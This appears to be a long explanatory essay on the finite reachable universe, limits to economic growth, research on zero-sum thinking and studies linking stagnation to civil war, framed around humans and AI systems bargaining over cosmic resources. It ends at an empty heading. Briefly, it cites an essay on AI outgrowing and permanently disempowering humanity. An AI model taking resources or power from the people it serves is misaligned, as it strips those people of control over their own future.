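# Finite cosmic resources and conflict over shares once growth ends

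## How much can a civilization reach, and when does its growth stop?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. On the standard account of cosmology, it is enormous but finite. A civilization that spreads through space can therefore grow for a very long time but not for ever. If it keeps growing, it eventually reaches saturation, the point at which someone has claimed every reachable resource and holdings can grow only at someone's expense. Some writers on the long-term future expect humans and AI systems to divide the endowment, by agreement or otherwise. Whether the end of growth would make their bargaining over shares calmer or more bitter is an open question. No civilization has been through anything like it. The nearest evidence comes from slowing economies, crowded farmland and closed frontiers on Earth, and applying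 it to the cosmos is always an inference. The physics, which determines how much there is to divide and how early growth slows, is better established.

### Why the reachable universe has an edge

Space is expanding, and the expansion has been speeding up for roughly the last six billion years. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. In the most widely accepted model, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy never changes, and in the long run the distances between galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity double about every 12 billion years.

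A signal that leaves Earth now has to cross gaps that widen while it travels. Let $a(t)$ be the scale factor, the size of space at time $t$ relative to its size today. Light always covers one light-year in a year, but on a map that shows the galaxies where they stand now, a light-year covered at time $t$ counts for only $1/a(t)$ of a light-year. The total distance that light can ever cover on this map is

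$$D = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

and everything depends on whether the integral converges. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* gives this as the exact condition for an event horizon, the distance beyond which nothing sent out now can ever arrive. If matter alone governed the expansion, $a(t)$ would grow as $t^{2/3}$ and the integral would have no limit. *The expanding universe* (2017), an introductory text, works through that case and finds no horizon: light gets to any galaxy eventually. When $a(t)$ grows exponentially, each billion years contributes less than the one before by a fixed factor, and the sum is finite.

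Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the horizon at a present-day distance of 16.5 billion light-years from Earth and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so fewer than 5% of its galaxies are still within reach. Assuming a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years, Ord estimates that there are 17.5 billion affectable galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain.

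The region is also shrinking. Its horizon moves inward across the map by about one light-year annually, so about three galaxies drop out of reach each year. That is a huge loss in absolute terms but only one part in 5 billion of the region. On Ord's figures, a civilization that waits a million years before setting out loses 0.02% of the endowment. Waiting a hundred million years loses 2%, and waiting a billion years loses 20%. A thousand years of negotiation beforehand would lose about one part in 5 million, so the shrinking is not a good reason to rush an agreement.

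### Four billion galaxies or twenty billion

Both of these counts are in use. In *If the stars were given out today*, Lovre takes Ord's 20 billion galaxies, assumes 100 billion stars in each, and divides the stars among living people in proportion to their wealth, which gives about 4.4 million stars per dollar. Vladimir Nesov uses about 4 billion galaxies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how little of the endowment might be left to humanity once AI outgrows it.

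Nesov's number comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Ord counts every galaxy that a light signal leaving now could reach, while Armstrong and Sandberg count the galaxies within range of a probe that starts at 99% of the speed of light and then coasts. The expansion of the universe slows coasting objects that have mass, so the probe gets about 13.3 billion light-years out instead of 16.5 billion, and a sphere of that radius has little more than half the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, so they find fewer than half as many per unit of volume. Together, these two differences reduce the count from 17.5 billion galaxies to 4.1 billion, with hardly any disagreement about cosmology.

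Speed matters more than either choice. Armstrong and Sandberg's total falls to 762 million galaxies for a launch at 80% of light speed and to 116 million at 50%. Craft that regained their speed at stops along the way would reach far more. Ord estimates that travelling at a steady half of light speed would give half the radius reachable at light speed, and so an eighth of the volume, or about 2 billion galaxies. Galaxies are also a poor unit for dividing resources. Ord points out that astronomers may yet find many small, faint ones, which would raise the count and make the average galaxy less impressive.

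The assumption that a civilization's reach has an edge at all is somewhat less safe than when Ord wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to trace the history of cosmic expansion, has produced data that fit better if dark energy changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts that preference at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data go into the fit. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, leave open whether the signal comes from new physics or systematic error. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe whose dark energy is constant on average, and one of the 20 inferred values consistent with DESI's.

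Most alternatives to constant dark energy still leave the endowment finite. Ord notes that a weaker form of dark energy has roughly the same effect as the constant kind, so long as the expansion keeps accelerating. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines a model in which dark energy decays so far that the universe may eventually collapse, which would also end growth. If the universe instead expands forever without accelerating, the integral for reachable distance diverges, and the limit on reachable galaxies disappears. Ord doubts that resources would be unlimited even then, because most matter would probably have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilizations would eventually surround the first one.

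### How soon exponential growth runs out

Even twenty billion galaxies could not sustain growth indefinitely at the rates people are used to. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy worked through an example on his blog, Do the Math, starting from a world energy use of 12 terawatts. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, a little below the 2.9% that US energy use had averaged since 1650, because 2.3% gives a convenient tenfold increase per century. The Sun's output is about 3 × 10¹³ times the starting figure, or thirteen and a half tenfold steps, so demand would match it after about 1,350 years. The Milky Way has some 100 billion stars, which adds eleven more steps, so demand would overtake the output of the whole galaxy after about 2,450 years.

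Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017) reports this calculation and adds that growth must reach its limit sooner, because the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across and nobody could collect all its starlight within 2,500 years of setting out. Vinding puts the limit more than 500 years earlier.

Expanding beyond the Milky Way to the rest of the affectable universe would delay the end of growth only briefly. Ord estimates that the affectable universe has about a billion times the starlight of the Milky Way, but at Murphy's rate of tenfold growth per century, energy use would increase by that factor in 900 years. Better ways of getting energy out of matter wouldn't add much time either. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole gives up 5.7%. That is at least 57 times as much energy, but at 2.3% growth a year, energy use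 increases 57-fold in under 180 years.

Murphy calls his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and intends the exercise as a reduction to absurdity. He thinks energy growth will probably slow anyway once population stabilizes. Neither point weakens the argument, which depends only on the premise that such growth cannot continue.

Vinding cites other limits that support the same conclusion. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that computing power doubling every two years would reach the theoretical maximum within 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman put the limit at 600 years at most, even for a civilization expanding at the speed of light. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Hanson expects growth to accelerate to a doubling about every two weeks,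 and Vinding estimates that the economy would then reach its limit within a century or two.

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld pointed out to Vinding that confident forecasts of limits have a poor record. Vinding replies that the failed forecasts relied on guesses about food and raw materials, which invention overturned, while his rest on well-tested physics. He allows a small chance of some unexpected way around the limits, such as drawing energy from dark energy. He is rightly less sure of the economic version of the argument, since it is harder to say how much value an atom can support than how much light a star gives off.

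### Growth at the frontier

Suppose, then, that exponential growth has ended and the civilization simply keeps spreading. If it moves outward at a constant speed $v$, after $t$ years it fills a sphere of radius $vt$. With resources spread evenly through space, its holdings $V$ are proportional to $t^3$, and their growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

A fast wave of settlement holds far more than a slow one of the same age, but both grow at the same percentage rate: 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after 1,000 years, and 0.0003% after a million. Expansion could keep up with Murphy's 2.3% annual growth for only about 130 years. Even so, each year adds more new territory than the last, because the surface of the sphere keeps getting larger.

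Matter isn't spread evenly. The Milky Way is a disc, and once the wave is wider than the disc is thick, the growth rate within the galaxy falls to about $2/t$. Space beyond the galaxy is mostly empty, so growth there comes in bursts. Over billions of light-years this unevenness averages out, but by then the expansion of space is slowing the wave's progress between galaxies, and the rate drops below $3/t$. Ord calculates that a civilization travelling at light speed would take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to get to 99% of them. At the halfway point, its holdings would be growing by less than one part in 10 billion a year.

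Development behind the frontier could add to growth for a while, but probably not for long in any one place. Armstrong and Sandberg describe self-copying machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. In their model, the machines use up the planet in 31 years. At a similar pace, a star system would be in full use within decades of the first arrival.

The remaining source of growth is better technology, which can get more computation, or more of whatever its owners want, from the same star. This growth lasts until technological maturity, when a civilization has developed nearly all the useful technology that physics allows. Nesov thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably reach that point much faster than it could settle the reachable universe. He doesn't derive this judgement, but it is hard to argue for the reverse when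 settlement takes tens of billions of years.

If Nesov is right, growth through invention stops first. For a very long time after that, growth comes only from expansion at the frontier, at a rate close to zero, until saturation. So for most purposes the parties would be living in an economy without growth billions of years before anyone claims the last galaxy.

### What growth does for a falling share

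What a party holds is its share multiplied by the total. If the total grows by 3% a year for 30 years, it ends up 2.43 times as large, and a party then needs only 1/2.43, or 41%, of its old share to hold as much as before. It can lose the other 59%. A party that starts with half of everything could drop to about a fifth and be no poorer. The same sum at other growth rates shows how quickly the cushion goes:

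| Yearly growth of the total | Total after 30 years (start = 100) | Part of its share a party can lose without holding less |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 243 | 59% |
| 1% | 135 | 26% |
| 0.3% | 109 | 9% |
| 0 | 100 | none |
| −1% | 74 | none: the share must rise by 35% |

The 0.3% row shows the frontier economy after its first thousand years. By then, most of the protection that growth gives a losing party is gone, even though nearly all of the endowment is still unclaimed.

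When total resources are growing, every party can gain at once, even one whose share is falling. When the total is constant, a party whose share falls ends up with fewer resources, but everyone can still keep what they have if shares don't change. When the total is shrinking, someone has to end up with less, however peacefully everyone behaves. A constant total may well affect conflict differently from a shrinking one, though the two are easy to confuse.

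A fixed total is also different from a zero-sum situation, in which one party's gain exactly equals the others' losses. Suppose humans and AI systems hold 100 galaxies between them and can't get more. The count of galaxies is zero-sum, because one more for one side is one fewer for the other. The two sides' welfare is not zero-sum, because a war that wrecks ten galaxies can leave both worse off, and a trade can leave both better off if they want different things. Percentage shares are zero-sum in every economy, even a booming one, because they always add up to 100. But while the total grows quickly, a party can give up percentage points and still become richer.

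## Does slow growth make people see life as zero-sum?

Growth can make up for a party's falling share, but this can calm a dispute only if the parties believe it. Zero-sum thinking is the belief, true or not, that one person or group can gain only if others lose. If slow growth spreads that belief, people might fight over shares even where a trade would leave everyone better off. Researchers have looked for this link in Mexican villages, in a Congolese city and in surveys across dozens of countries. They found one, but only a small part of it concerns growth itself.

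### Foster's villages

The idea comes from anthropology. Foster (1965), in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good*, drew on fieldwork in Tzintzuntzan, a village in the Mexican state of Michoacán, and argued that peasants treat everything desirable, from land and wealth to health, love and honour, as if it existed in a fixed amount. If nobody can add to the total and nothing comes in from outside, one family can gain only if another loses. Any visible success then worries the whole village, because nobody can be sure who has lost as a result.

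Foster inferred the villagers' zero-sum view from their behaviour, since none of them ever stated it to him. Potters who had learned a new technique from a neighbour insisted they had invented it themselves. Families hid their gains. A man who got rich came under pressure to sponsor an expensive fiesta, which turned his money into harmless prestige, and people who broke the rules faced gossip, slander, witchcraft and occasionally violence. But neighbours rarely resented the savings men brought home from seasonal work in the United States, because earning that money had left nobody else in the village poorer.

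Foster thought that a peasant who believes he can gain wealth only at another's expense is "usually very near the truth". Land was scarce, tools had hardly changed in centuries, and extra work produced almost nothing more. The psychologist David McClelland had blamed slow development on a missing "need for achievement". Foster replied that villagers who showed such a need were punished for it, and that villagers would quickly lose their caution once effort brought rewards. The belief is harder to defend outside economics. For example, many Latin American villagers thought that the body never replaces lost blood, which is false. Foster also thought that the economic belief was becoming unrealistic as national economies opened up around the villages, so people could go on holding it after it had stopped being true.

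So Foster's case mostly involves people correctly describing an economy that doesn't grow. It can't show whether people used to growth come to see life as zero-sum when growth slows. Testing that requires comparing people with different economic histories.

### What 20,400 Americans believe

The largest such comparison for one country is by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, who surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

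- If one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of the others.

A left-wing respondent might agree with the last statement and reject the second, and a right-wing one might do the reverse. But answers to the four statements are positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues treated the common factor behind the answers as a general outlook. Their index of it runs from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The index also captures people who think that when one side gains, the others lose more than that side gains.

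The researchers then asked where respondents, their parents and their grandparents grew up, how well off each household had been compared with other families at the time, and whether any ancestor had been an immigrant or enslaved. The table shows the average differences in the index, adjusted for age, gender, education, party and other factors.

| Experience | Difference in the index | In standard deviations |
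|---|---|---|
| Respondent's household stands one step higher (of five) than the parents' did | −0.022 | −0.10 |
| Respondent is an immigrant | −0.044 | −0.21 |
| Respondent was born in the US to an immigrant parent | −0.030 | −0.14 |
| Respondent is Black rather than White | +0.048 | +0.23 |
| Black respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.020 | +0.10 |
| White respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.144 | +0.68 |

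All of these are correlations, and people who see life as zero-sum may remember their families' pasts differently. This is a particular concern for the last row, where "enslaved" covered indentured servitude, wartime internment and the Holocaust as well as slavery in the American South, and only 6% of White respondents reported such an ancestor. It is less of a concern for mobility, because the pattern also appears when Chinoy and colleagues replace remembered income with the occupations of parents and grandparents.

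Chinoy and colleagues don't explain why families that moved up are less zero-sum in outlook while families that moved down are not significantly more so. They measured standing relative to other families, and families can still trade places in an economy of constant size. If moving up makes people less zero-sum and moving down doesn't make them more so, an economy with plenty of movement between ranks would have less zero-sum thinking than one with none, even at zero growth. That is an inference from a correlation, and the asymmetry might not hold in a society where moving up always visibly pushed someone else down.

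### Growth in childhood

There is less direct evidence on growth. Younger Americans are more zero-sum in their thinking than older ones, and they also grew up when growth was slower. Incomes in the poorer half of the population rose strongly before 1970, but since then they have changed by between −5% and +14% per decade. *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the authors attribute the age gap to childhood growth rather than to age. The paper itself, however, acknowledges that US data alone can't separate the two explanations, because everyone born in a given year is the same age and lived through the same national economy.

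Chinoy and colleagues therefore turned to the World Values Survey, in which respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Countries boomed and stagnated at different times, so the researchers could compare people within the same country and survey who had lived through faster or slower growth in their first 20 years, while adjusting for age and year of birth. Among 91,029 people, those who grew up during faster growth tended to think in less zero-sum terms. The slope is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

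But the predicted effect is small. If income per person grows by 3% a year for 20 years, a country ends up 81% richer. The predicted gap between the answers of someone raised in that country and someone raised in a country with no growth is about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale. National growth is a crude measure of what any one child's family went through, so the effect of the growth people actually felt could be much larger. Still, these results give no reason to think that two decades of stagnation make a trusting population suspicious.

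### An experiment in Kananga

Foster's villagers lived with a fixed stock for centuries, which is long enough for a culture to adapt to it. Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, modelled how that might happen. Two people are paired, and each chooses how much effort to make. The payoff to person $i$, working with or against person $j$, is

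$$U = A\left(\sqrt{x_i} - \alpha\sqrt{x_j}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}x_i$$

where $x$ is effort, $A$ is the state of technology, and $\alpha$, which runs from just above 0 to 1, is the fraction of each person's output that comes out of the other's pocket. Now suppose that people can hold a false belief, such as a fear of witchcraft, that makes them expect to lose a fraction $\theta$ of what they produce. They choose effort $(1-\theta)^2A^2$, which is lower the stronger the belief.

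When $\alpha = 1/2$, two people without the belief each put in effort $A^2$ and get a payoff of zero, because their efforts cancel out. If both expect to lose half of what they make, each puts in a quarter of that effort and gets $A^2/8$. The false belief makes both better off, since much of the work it discourages only took from the other person. A sceptic paired with a believer would get even more, $A^2/4$, so the belief can spread only if believers mostly deal with one another. In general, the strength of belief that prevails is $\theta^* = \sigma\alpha$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly people pair off with others who share their beliefs.

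Bergeron and colleagues tested this in Kananga, a city of 1.6 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with about 200 respondents in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. People who saw life there as more zero-sum reported feeling more envy. A one-standard-deviation rise in the zero-sum score went with a rise in envy of a third of a standard deviation in the first survey and a fifth in the second. The link between zero-sum views and witchcraft beliefs was clear in 2015 but not in 2019. Zero-sum views had a weak negative link with education, employment and perceived wealth, which was the closest the researchers came to testing whether such beliefs hold people back.

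Zero-sum scores fell from 0.37 to 0.16 between the two surveys. Bergeron and colleagues think the influx of foreign aid after fighting in 2016 and 2017 made the city feel less like a closed system. If so, outside resources can change beliefs within a few years, much as Foster's villagers made an exception for wages from the United States. But the two surveys covered different people, before and after a war, so aid is only one possible explanation.

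The team also ran an experiment, which gives the best causal evidence here. It brought 124 people into a lab in groups of about eight. Some took a French test in which the best scorer received 15,000 Congolese francs, the runner-up 5,000 and everyone else 500, so one person's prize ruled out another's. Others drew marbles for the same prizes and put each marble back, so any number of people could win. Everyone then played a game in which they could privately spend 100 francs to cut another player's payoff by 500, spend 100 to raise it by 500, or do nothing. Players cut winners' payoffs 22% of the time after the marble draw and 44% after the test. The test had no such effect on how they treated losers, and it didn't make them less generous.

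Doubling the rate of spite is a large effect, but the two conditions differed in more than whether the prizes were zero-sum. One rewarded French and the other rewarded luck, and people may resent a neighbour who shows off an education more than one who draws a red marble. Bergeron and colleagues adjusted for the other player's schooling, job and apparent success, and the effect remained. They also had a reason to use luck, since Foster had found that villagers don't see lucky gains as taken from others. Still, it would have been a cleaner comparison to have players take the French test for prizes that everyone could win. The experiment also doesn't test growth, because it varied how people won the money while the total stayed about the same on average.

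### Friedman's two comparisons

Benjamin Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) makes the best-known argument that growth improves how people treat each other. Friedman argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. Growth can satisfy the first comparison for nearly everyone at once, but nothing can do that for the second, because not everyone can be ahead. When people are clearly better off than they used to be, they mind less about their rank and more easily accept that others are rising too. When growth stops, only the comparison with others is left. A critical review from the Foundation for Economic Education summarizes the result as a feeling that change is zero-sum and that anyone who gets ahead must be doing so at somebody's expense.

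In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, Friedman supports this by linking stagnant American incomes to the Jim Crow segregation laws and anti-immigrant agitation of the 1880s and 1890s, the revived Ku Klux Klan and immigration quotas of the 1920s, and the militia movement of the 1980s and early 1990s. The 1920s are an awkward example, since most people remember them as a boom. Many other cases are awkward for his argument too. The New York Sun's *The Church of GDP* points out that Britain introduced old-age pensions and unemployment insurance between 1908 and 1911, when growth was weak, and that Chile, South Korea and China grew fast under authoritarian governments.

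The Great Depression is the most difficult case for Friedman's thesis that hard times make people mean. American output collapsed after 1929, yet the New Deal followed, with a broader commitment to opportunity for all citizens. Friedman himself calls the 1930s a major exception. FEE's reviewer objects that he is explaining away evidence against his thesis. The objection has some merit, because the hardest time in modern American history ought to be a good example of the effect he describes.

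Several explanations could soften the problem the Depression poses for Friedman. A 2009 blog post, *moral consequences of economic growth*, suggests that the rise in real wages for people who kept their jobs was what mattered. Most workers did keep their jobs, so for a majority the comparison with their own past may have been less bleak than the national figures. The timing also helps Friedman a little, because the economy hit bottom in 1933 and most of the New Deal's laws passed during a fast recovery, though unemployment was still very high. A slump that hurts nearly everyone may also give people no obvious winner to blame. But one Depression is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

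Chinoy and colleagues found that people who think in zero-sum terms want more redistribution. If hard times made Americans think more in these terms, we would expect them to vote for something like the New Deal. Friedman could then be right that stagnation makes people see each other's gains as losses, but wrong that this makes them less willing to share. This is a conjecture, because nobody surveyed zero-sum thinking in the 1930s.

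### Sharing, exclusion and spite

American evidence mostly suggests that people who see life as zero-sum want a fairer split rather than a fight. Chinoy and colleagues find that zero-sum thinkers favour higher taxes on the rich, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and Black Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for redistribution is higher at the top of the zero-sum index than at the bottom by 0.13 among households earning under $25,000 and by 0.20 among those earning over $100,000. The link may be stronger among high earners, who would have to pay, because those who believe high incomes come at the expense of the poor feel they owe something. These effects are moderate. One standard deviation more zero-sum thinking is associated with 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations more support for redistribution, compared with 0.50 for one standard deviation more loyalty to the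 Democratic Party.

Zero-sum thinkers also want tighter limits on immigration. For people without recent immigrant ancestors, the same move up the index raises anti-immigration views by 0.17. The index includes a statement about non-citizens that is nearly a question about immigration already, and without it the figure drops to 0.07, which is still clearly above zero. Many people seem to want both a more even split among citizens and fewer people entitled to a share. This combination doesn't match either American party well, and Democrats with the most zero-sum outlook voted for Donald Trump in 2016 more often than other Democrats did.

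None of the researchers applies this pattern to AI. If it did carry over, zero-sum beliefs could lead to demands for sharing when humans and AI systems saw each other as members of one society with claims on common resources, and to demands for exclusion when they saw each other as outsiders.

The Kananga game is less comforting about open hostility. Its players had no vote and no tax system. They could act on resentment only by destroying someone else's money at their own expense, and many did, although each cut left the two players 600 francs poorer between them. Foster thought that people who feel threatened in this way either cooperate very closely or look out only for themselves, and that peasants seem always to choose the second. He wasn't sure why, but he suggested that farming families could manage without much help, and that outside rulers discouraged local leaders who might have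 organized cooperation. Both explanations concern institutions, so zero-sum thinking may well lead to tax reform in one place and sabotage in another. None of these studies measured organized violence, so we need other evidence to tell whether economic shocks lead to it.

### When growth has stopped for good

Nearly everyone in the modern surveys grew up in a world where growth was normal, even if their own country grew slowly for a couple of decades. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how people react when growth disappoints them than of how people think when they have never known growth and don't expect any.

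The studies also treat zero-sum thinking as an outlook that may or may not fit the facts. At saturation, some of it would fit. The statement that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone would be false of matter and energy, and a party that rejected it would be well informed. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from "there are no more galaxies" that "anything that helps them hurts us", because that ignores trade and the losses war causes. The survey questions don't separate these two beliefs, so the studies can't show how often people who correctly hold the first also come to hold the second.

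Foster's villages are a better guide to the long run, and they were fairly stable, though the overall picture is mixed. Foster quotes two scholars of rural China, Hsiao-Tung Fei and Chih-I Chang, who argued that people learn contentment in a closed economy, because striving for more means taking from others, and acquisitiveness in an expanding one. Similarly, in the Kananga model, beliefs that discourage effort can spread and leave everyone better off when much of people's effort only takes from others. Conflict may therefore be worst during the change from growth to no growth, when people still have the ambitions they formed in an expanding economy. Neither Foster nor Bergeron and colleagues tested this.

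But the villages' stability came with distrust. Villagers concealed what they had, refused joint projects and were reluctant to let neighbours see how strong they were. Such habits would seriously hamper any negotiation over shares, because each side needs to know what the other could do if talks failed. The villages also belonged to larger states that held the real power, so they don't show how equals behave with nobody above them. And in the model, norms of contentment spread because people copy whoever is doing well, which an AI system with fixed goals might never do.

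Friedman's mechanism may also work differently once growth has ended for good. In a human economy that no longer grows, most people can still be better off at fifty than they were at twenty. They start out poor, build up skills and savings, and eventually make way for someone younger, so the total can stay the same. People can therefore keep enjoying the comparison with their own past for as long as generations replace each other. A party that lives for billions of years and already holds all it will ever get can't get satisfaction this way.

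## Is it stagnation or decline that leads to civil conflict?

Unlike the studies of zero-sum thinking, research on civil war measures organized violence, and much of it concludes that bad economies raise the risk of such violence. But a bad economy can be poor, with low income per person; stagnant, with income that has stopped growing; or shrinking, with income that is falling.

A civilization at saturation would be immensely rich and would no longer grow, but it needn't shrink for a very long time. If poverty causes civil war, such a civilization faces little danger. If shrinking causes it, the danger comes later, when resources run down. The end of growth is itself dangerous only if stagnation causes war. None of the researchers below draws this connection to saturation.

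### Income and growth before a war

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, compared five-year periods in 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. They counted an internal conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5% of the deaths. They found 79 such wars.

| Average | Periods in which war broke out | Periods that stayed peaceful |
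|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,645 | $4,219 |
| Growth per person over the previous five years | −0.23% a year | 1.74% a year |

The average country on the eve of war was poor and had almost no economic growth, but that average could include both growing and collapsing economies. After adjusting for schooling, exports, population and other factors, Collier and Hoeffler estimated that one extra percentage point of growth cut the risk of war over the next five years from 11.5% to 10.4%. When they excluded the worst collapses, such as Angola in the early 1970s and Iraq in the early 1980s, the effect was only slightly smaller, and they concluded that slow growth raises the risk even without a collapse.

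This is probably the best evidence that stagnation is dangerous, but it is weaker than it seems because removing the worst collapses still leaves the milder contractions in the data. The method also assumes that each percentage point of growth matters about equally, so it can't show whether dropping from 3% growth to 1% is as dangerous as dropping from 1% to −1%.

The evidence on poverty looks stronger. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) used data from 1945 to 1999 to estimate that an otherwise typical country had an 18% chance of a civil war breaking out over a decade if its income was at the tenth percentile, 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth. Ethnic diversity, which many people blame for civil wars, made no clear difference once they adjusted for income. Neither did income inequality, although the data on it were poor.

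None of this establishes cause and effect. People who expect a war stop investing, so income can fall before the fighting starts. Measuring the economy a few years earlier doesn't solve the problem if investors already expected the war by then. A corrupt or fragile government can also cause both a weak economy and a rebellion.

A partial remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. When Collier and Hoeffler did this, the estimated effect of growth fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They call it a very severe test, because it discards every country that never had a war and leaves only 145 observations. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that the link between income level and civil war also disappears worldwide after adjustment for lasting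 differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in a given year, but that it remains in Sub-Saharan Africa after the same adjustments.

### Rain as a natural experiment

Africa is also where researchers have tried hardest to isolate the effect of growth. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They used changes in rainfall to isolate that effect, because a coming war can slow growth but can't cause a drought. In the median country, farmers irrigated only 1% of cropland, so a dry year hurt the whole economy.

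Their method has two steps, which in simplified form are

$$\text{growth}_{t} = a + c_0\,\Delta R_{t} + c_1\,\Delta R_{t-1}$$

$$\text{conflict}_{t} = b + \gamma_0\,\widehat{\text{growth}}_{t} + \gamma_1\,\widehat{\text{growth}}_{t-1}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the percentage change in rainfall from one year to the next, and the hats mark the part of growth that rainfall predicts. The researchers also allowed each country its own average and trend. In the first step, they found that 10% more rain than the year before added about half a percentage point to growth. In the second, they tested whether conflict was less common after growth that came from rain. This excluded any growth that politics or investors' fears might have caused.

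The estimate of $\gamma_1$ was −2.55, so a five-point fall in growth raised the chance of conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths were under way in 27% of all country-years, so a typical country's chance would rise from 27% to about 40%. The standard error of 1.10 implies a wide range for this increase, from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

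Rain also predicted growth only weakly, which makes the second step less reliable. When Miguel and colleagues related conflict directly to growth, without using rain, they found no significant link. They suspect that unreliable African income statistics hid the true effect, though they admit that some of their own results cast doubt on this explanation. The 12 points refer to all conflicts under way in a given year, including those that had started earlier.

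This method counts a drop in growth from 6% to 1% the same as a drop from zero to −5%, although the economy shrinks only in the second case. But incomes in these countries were already falling by about half a percent a year on average, so a five-point fall in growth usually meant that people became poorer. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of bad shocks and good ones, so their study can't show that crossing from growth into decline is especially dangerous.

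The researchers were surprised that the effect was about the same in richer and more democratic African countries as in the others. They think even the democracies lacked the institutions to respond to a bad year. They couldn't use rainfall to test whether stronger states elsewhere would cope better, because outside Africa it is too weakly tied to growth.

### The dispute over how to measure rain

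In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the earlier study, Ciccone (2011) objected to measuring rainfall by its change from the previous year. If a region that normally gets 100 units of rain gets 140 one year and 100 the next, rainfall has dropped by 29% even though there has been no drought. Such drops are common because rainfall usually returns to normal after an extreme year.

Ciccone showed how this could mislead. Let the chance of conflict depend on the logarithm of rainfall this year, last year and the year before that, with weights $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If rainfall in one year is unrelated to rainfall in the next, a researcher who uses only changes will estimate the effect of last year's change as

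$$b = \frac{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 2\alpha_2}{3}$$

If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are zero and $\alpha_2$ is 0.15, then $b$ is −0.10. Falling rain then appears to cause conflict, although conflict is just more common two years after heavy rain. The original data on outbreaks of conflict fit this pattern quite well, with an estimated weight of 0.156 on rain two years earlier and a negligible −0.026 on the previous year's rain. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, Ciccone went further and argued that temporary bad years lower the risk of conflict.

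Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* by repeating the two-step analysis with the amount of rain instead of the change in rain. The estimated effect fell by about a quarter, to 1.9 percentage points of conflict for each point of lost growth, and was borderline statistically significant. The weights on the last two years' rain were −0.115 and +0.110. One would expect weights of equal size and opposite sign if the change in rainfall is what matters.

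The two sides are partly discussing different things. The reply uses ongoing conflicts, and Ciccone's own figures for those are similar, at about −0.10 and +0.13. His objection is much stronger for outbreaks, where a dry year seems to make no difference. All of these estimates are imprecise, but they are better evidence that bad years keep wars going than that bad years start them.

Ciccone also extended the data to 2009 and found no robust link between rain and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rain no longer predicted African growth after 1999, perhaps because other parts of the economy had expanded, so the later data are of little use for studying how economic shocks affect conflict. Their reply is fair, but it means that nobody can confirm the original result by applying the same method to later years.

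In *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath also accused Ciccone of using faulty code and outdated data, and he traced one disagreement to 41 observations they had left out. Most worrying, Miguel and Satyanath themselves reported that the newest version of the conflict database had a correlation of only 0.85 with the version they had used in 2004, so results could change even for the same countries and years. The estimate of 12 percentage points is too fragile to treat as established.

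### Cheaper recruits and bigger prizes

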